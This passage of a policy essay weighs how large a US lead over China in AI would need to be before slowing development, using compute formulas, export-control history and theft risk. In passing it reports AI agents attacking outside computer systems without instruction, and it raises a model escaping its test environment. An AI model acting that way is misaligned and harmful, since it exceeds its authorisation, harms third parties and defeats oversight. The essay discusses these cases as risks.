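| Keep China from ever building a certain model | China's own compute | None |

The last row has no stopping rule because a lead only gives the US more time. Developers need less compute every year to reach a given ability, so China would probably reach it eventually even if its stock of chips never grew.

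### As large as possible

Three weeks before the first chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser said the US must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, but he gave no number (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the US had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies.

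Under the old sliding-scale approach, selling China a chip no longer threatened the lead once American companies had moved two generations past it. Sullivan's approach has no such stopping point, since a larger lead is always possible. He also cited the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could hurt an adversary and even gradually weaken its armed forces, a goal that also has no obvious limit. In January 2026 the Trump administration partly returned to the sliding scale when it agreed to license the H200 but not the newer Blackwell chips.

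Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* argues that the US and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic wants this lead so that democracies set the rules for AI, labs feel less pressure to skip safety work, and the US has more leverage in safety talks with China. Anthropic would also gain commercially if Chinese competitors fell further behind.

That target is ambitious. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the US about 11 times as much compute as China. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year (*g* = 15), the formula for converting compute into months gives a lead of 10.6 months. A 24-month lead would take a 225-fold advantage. Anthropic's range is easier to reach if effective compute grows more slowly, or if the leader's methods also improve faster than the follower's.

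### Time to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive wants the lead for a more specific reason, which is to give safety work time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

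In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He too therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible," but so that American companies have room to slow down.

The measured US lead is seven months, or about nine if we allow for unreleased models. If China keeps its pace, each month of delay in American models shortens that lead by a month, so a one-year delay would leave China three to five months ahead. To slow down by a year and still be seven months ahead, the US would need a lead of 19 months.

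Amodei's plan would need China to slow down as well, or the lead to grow, and he proposes both. The last of his three steps is coordination with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs chip restrictions and measures against model theft and distillation.

The lead could well grow in 2027. Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects defenses against distillation to slow Chinese labs' intermediate releases first, and limits on rented compute to hamper the large training runs behind their flagship models later.

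Anthropic has so far delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and now keeps a new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a 90-day wait delayed every generation of models by the full 90 days, a seven-month lead would last a little over two generations. The actual delay should be shorter, since people and older models can keep working during the wait.

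A single American company's closest competitors are other American labs, not Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The lead over China becomes the main limit on how long a company can delay only if American companies slow down together.

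Some people think no achievable lead would be enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. Taken literally, the formula requires about 760,000 times China's compute for a five-year lead, which no export control could deliver. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. He would have the US continue only if China refused, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which measuring the US–China gap cannot settle.

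### Warning before a dangerous ability spreads

A lead can also give defenders time to prepare. Claude Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. As a result, according to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they averaged per month in 2025.

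This warning lasts until a Chinese model can do the same. The table counts from April 7, when Anthropic announced its model.

| Basis for the estimate | Chinese match | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's measured lag in cybersecurity | August to November 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Average lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026 | Mid-November 2026 | 7 months |
| Elon Musk's forecast, made in June | Early 2027 | 9 to 11 months |
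| scaling01's fitted trend | March 2027 | 11 months |

Musk's forecast was about Fable, the public model with almost the same ability. Mint reports that Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". The first two rows probably understate the wait, because they apply an average lag to an unusually large American jump. Kimi K3's failure with the most serious exploits in July also suggests a longer wait.

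Whether four or eleven months is enough depends on what needs repair. Firefox received about 20 months' worth of bug fixes in one month, and browsers usually update themselves, but the software that runs a power station or a hospital scanner may go years without an update. A sensible stopping rule would therefore name the systems that need repair, and the government would judge whether the warning was long enough by how many of them were still exposed.

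Sharing a model with outside defenders earlier gives them more warning, even though it does not widen the lead. For example, they could have used the six weeks when only Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview.

The warning can also end at different times for different attackers. The Chinese government could use a Chinese model as soon as a lab finished it, but criminals might have to wait until the lab released the weights, when anyone could remove the model's safeguards. If Chinese labs keep more of their best models closed, as Anthropic thinks they are starting to do, defenders will get more time against criminals but not against the Chinese government.

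### A fixed ratio or a sales cap

A ratio gives officials a clear threshold to maintain. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage in compute at 9 to 1 and suggests, as one option, holding American spending on AI research and development at twice China's. The rest could go to safety, security and running models.

Parrack estimates that an American lab with 3.5 times a Chinese lab's compute does research about 1.9 times as fast. Research doesn't split neatly into parallel tasks, so its speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Twice the R&D compute would then make research about 1.4 times as fast, and the American lead would keep growing even though most American chips were used for work other than R&D.

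The first problem with this rule is that nobody knows how much compute China uses for R&D. If China's accessible compute is at the upper end of ChinaTalk's range instead of the median, and the share used for R&D is unchanged, an intended ratio of 2 to 1 would be about 1.2 to 1.

National ratios also don't show how each country divides its chips. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, China has 15 percent of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of that, or 10 percent of the world's total, into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American company then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, which the formula converts to a lead of two to three months.

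A ratio can also hold steady while China becomes more capable. Under a cap of 10 percent of American compute, such as the one John Moolenaar proposed, China's allowance would quadruple whenever American compute did. This is acceptable if the purpose is to stay ahead, but to stop China from training a model that can design weapons, the US would need to limit China's total compute and lower that limit as training methods improved.

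A cap on sales, such as the one on H200s, guarantees even less, because it doesn't cover smuggled chips, rented chips or the chips Huawei makes.

A large compute ratio lets the leading country run more AI. Suppose the US has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and each spends half a unit on R&D. The US then has 8.5 units left for running models and China has half a unit, an advantage of 17 to 1. Even if both countries had equally good models, the US could run many more copies to defend its networks or do other work.

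### What slowing down would cost

Whether a lead is large enough to allow a slowdown depends on how much of the lead the slowdown would use up. If the United States gave up half of its AI compute, with *g* at 15, its lead would shrink by 12 × ln(2)/ln(15), or 3.1 months. The lead would not keep shrinking if American compute then grew as fast as before.

| Share of US compute given up | Cost if *g* = 15 | Cost if *g* = 5 |
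|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.3 months | 2.1 months |
| Half | 3.1 months | 5.2 months |
| Three quarters | 6.1 months | 10.3 months |

Halving American compute would reduce a seven-month lead to about four months. Cutting it by three quarters would eliminate nearly all of that lead, or put the US behind if progress is slow. American labs' compute has been quadrupling every year, so adding no chips for a year would shrink the lead about as much as a three-quarters cut.

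ChinaTalk examines two ways of slowing down. In the first, the US restricts what labs can use, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that the US would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. One reason is that, by the arithmetic above, a large cut in compute delays labs by only a few months. Another is that Chinese labs advance partly by copying American ones, so slower American progress leaves them less to copy.

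This conclusion assumes that China stays short of chips. Parrack lists two objections to slowing down: export controls could fail, and China could pool its compute. The formula also can't estimate the effect of a ban on using AI for research, which could slow progress far more than a cut in chips if AI is doing much of the research.

However, a slower pace might lose less time than the table suggests because labs would have fewer accidents. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Slowing down would have saved that time only if it had prevented those failures, which is plausible but hard to show.

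In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American labs keep building at full speed but hold each model back longer for safety tests. The effect depends on how much Chinese labs need the released models. The next table assumes a seven-month lead and an extra six-month hold.

| How much later the Chinese match comes | Lag by release date | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| No later, because China doesn't need American models | 1 month | 7 months |
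| 3 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 6 months, because China depends on them completely | 7 months | 13 months |

ChinaTalk's reasoning is close to the last row. If fast-following is worth about six months to Chinese labs, a six-month hold denies them about six months of new models. Since distillation is probably worth two to six months, the true gap would probably widen, while the published lag would shrink or stay about the same. American officials who watched only public rankings might then think the policy was failing.

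Holding models back also protects them more thoroughly from copying than the labs' current defenses do. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data, according to ChinaTalk. Resellers can't do this with a model that nobody outside the lab can use.

But ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as slowing AI down, because capabilities inside the labs keep growing just as fast. A delay gives testers time to find a fault before the public gets the model, but it doesn't help if the model is already dangerous inside the company, for example because it escapes its test environment. Delays would also lose the labs revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

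### Why six months may be worth more than it was

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argued that "every month of lead will matter for safety too" because competitors in a tight race would abandon caution just as AI was improving fastest. Each month of lead could also come to mean a larger difference in ability.

Suppose a new American model triples the speed of AI research and a Chinese lab gets an equal model six months later. During those six months the American lab makes 18 months' worth of progress at the old rate. The Chinese lab then speeds up too, so it stays six months behind, but the gap in ability is three times as wide. A six-month lead is 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent rate of 14 points a year, and 21 points at triple that rate, which is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

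However, faster progress also means that a given compute advantage gives a lead of fewer months. If effective compute grew 225-fold a year instead of 15-fold, a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of about six months instead of twelve. The gap in ability would be the same, because each month would count for twice as much.

AI that speeds up research widens the gap only if it improves the leader's methods more than the follower's. Anthropic expects labs with more compute to pull further ahead in methods as AI does more of the research. At Parrack's estimate of 1.9 times the research speed, an American lab would gain almost 11 months on its Chinese counterpart every year, measured at the Chinese lab's pace. Some of that gain would disappear if the Chinese lab could copy the new methods.

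### A lead that someone could steal

American labs probably have a larger lead than their public models show. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie said the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies keep their strongest models to themselves. But spies would also want to steal these unreleased models most.

If a Chinese lab stole the weights of a finished but unreleased American model, it could go from seven months behind the best public model to ahead of it in a day. The US would no longer have time to slow down, and defenders would have no warning. The US would still have its advantage in chips, so it could run more copies of the model and would probably build the next one sooner. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" without better security and, citing a 2024 study by the think tank RAND, argues that the labs aren't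 on track to keep out a state on their own.

It can therefore make sense to use part of a lead to protect the rest. For example, if a seven-month lead has a 30 percent chance of vanishing through theft, its expected length is 4.9 months. If six weeks of security work shortened the lead to 5.6 months but cut that chance to 5 percent, the expected length would rise to 5.3 months. Anthropic cited protecting its next model's weights as one reason for its own six-week delay.

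### Whether any number would satisfy

Qian asked people in Washington who wanted the US to have a larger lead before slowing down, "How far ahead is far ahead?" None had a clear answer. Qian concludes that how large a lead Americans want depends more on how threatened they feel than on benchmarks. When people hear that Chinese models are months behind, they point to China's engineers, data or electricity instead.

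Qian considers many of these fears exaggerated. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two thirds of it. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If such fears determine how large a lead is required before regulating, resolving one would leave the others, and "get ahead first" could always be used as an argument against regulation.

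Officials' statements fit this account. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. He could have drawn the same conclusion from a twelve-month lead. Sullivan in 2022 and Amodei in 2026 both wanted the largest possible lead, although the controls, the models and the measured lag had all changed between those years.

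There are also reasons besides fear to want a larger lead than the benchmarks show. The measured lag can change by months within a year, the tests behind it have known flaws, and a theft could suddenly erase the lead. A government that slowed down and then found itself behind might not be able to catch up. Even someone who agreed with Qian about electricity and talent could reasonably want a margin for these risks.

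The lead needed is the expected delay plus a margin for measurement error. If the US planned to halve its AI compute, which would set it back about three months, and wanted a three-month margin, it would need a six-month lead. Its current lead of about seven months would be enough for that, but not for a one-year delay, which would require 15 months with the same margin. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reasons similarly. It estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years and argues that safety measures would affect the race too little to matter. The formula gives only about ten months for the same advantage, but that would still cover a modest slowdown.

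A lag of more than a year would test Qian's account. People who want the lead in order to slow down should then be willing to start slowing down. If they ask for two years instead, Qian will have been right about them.
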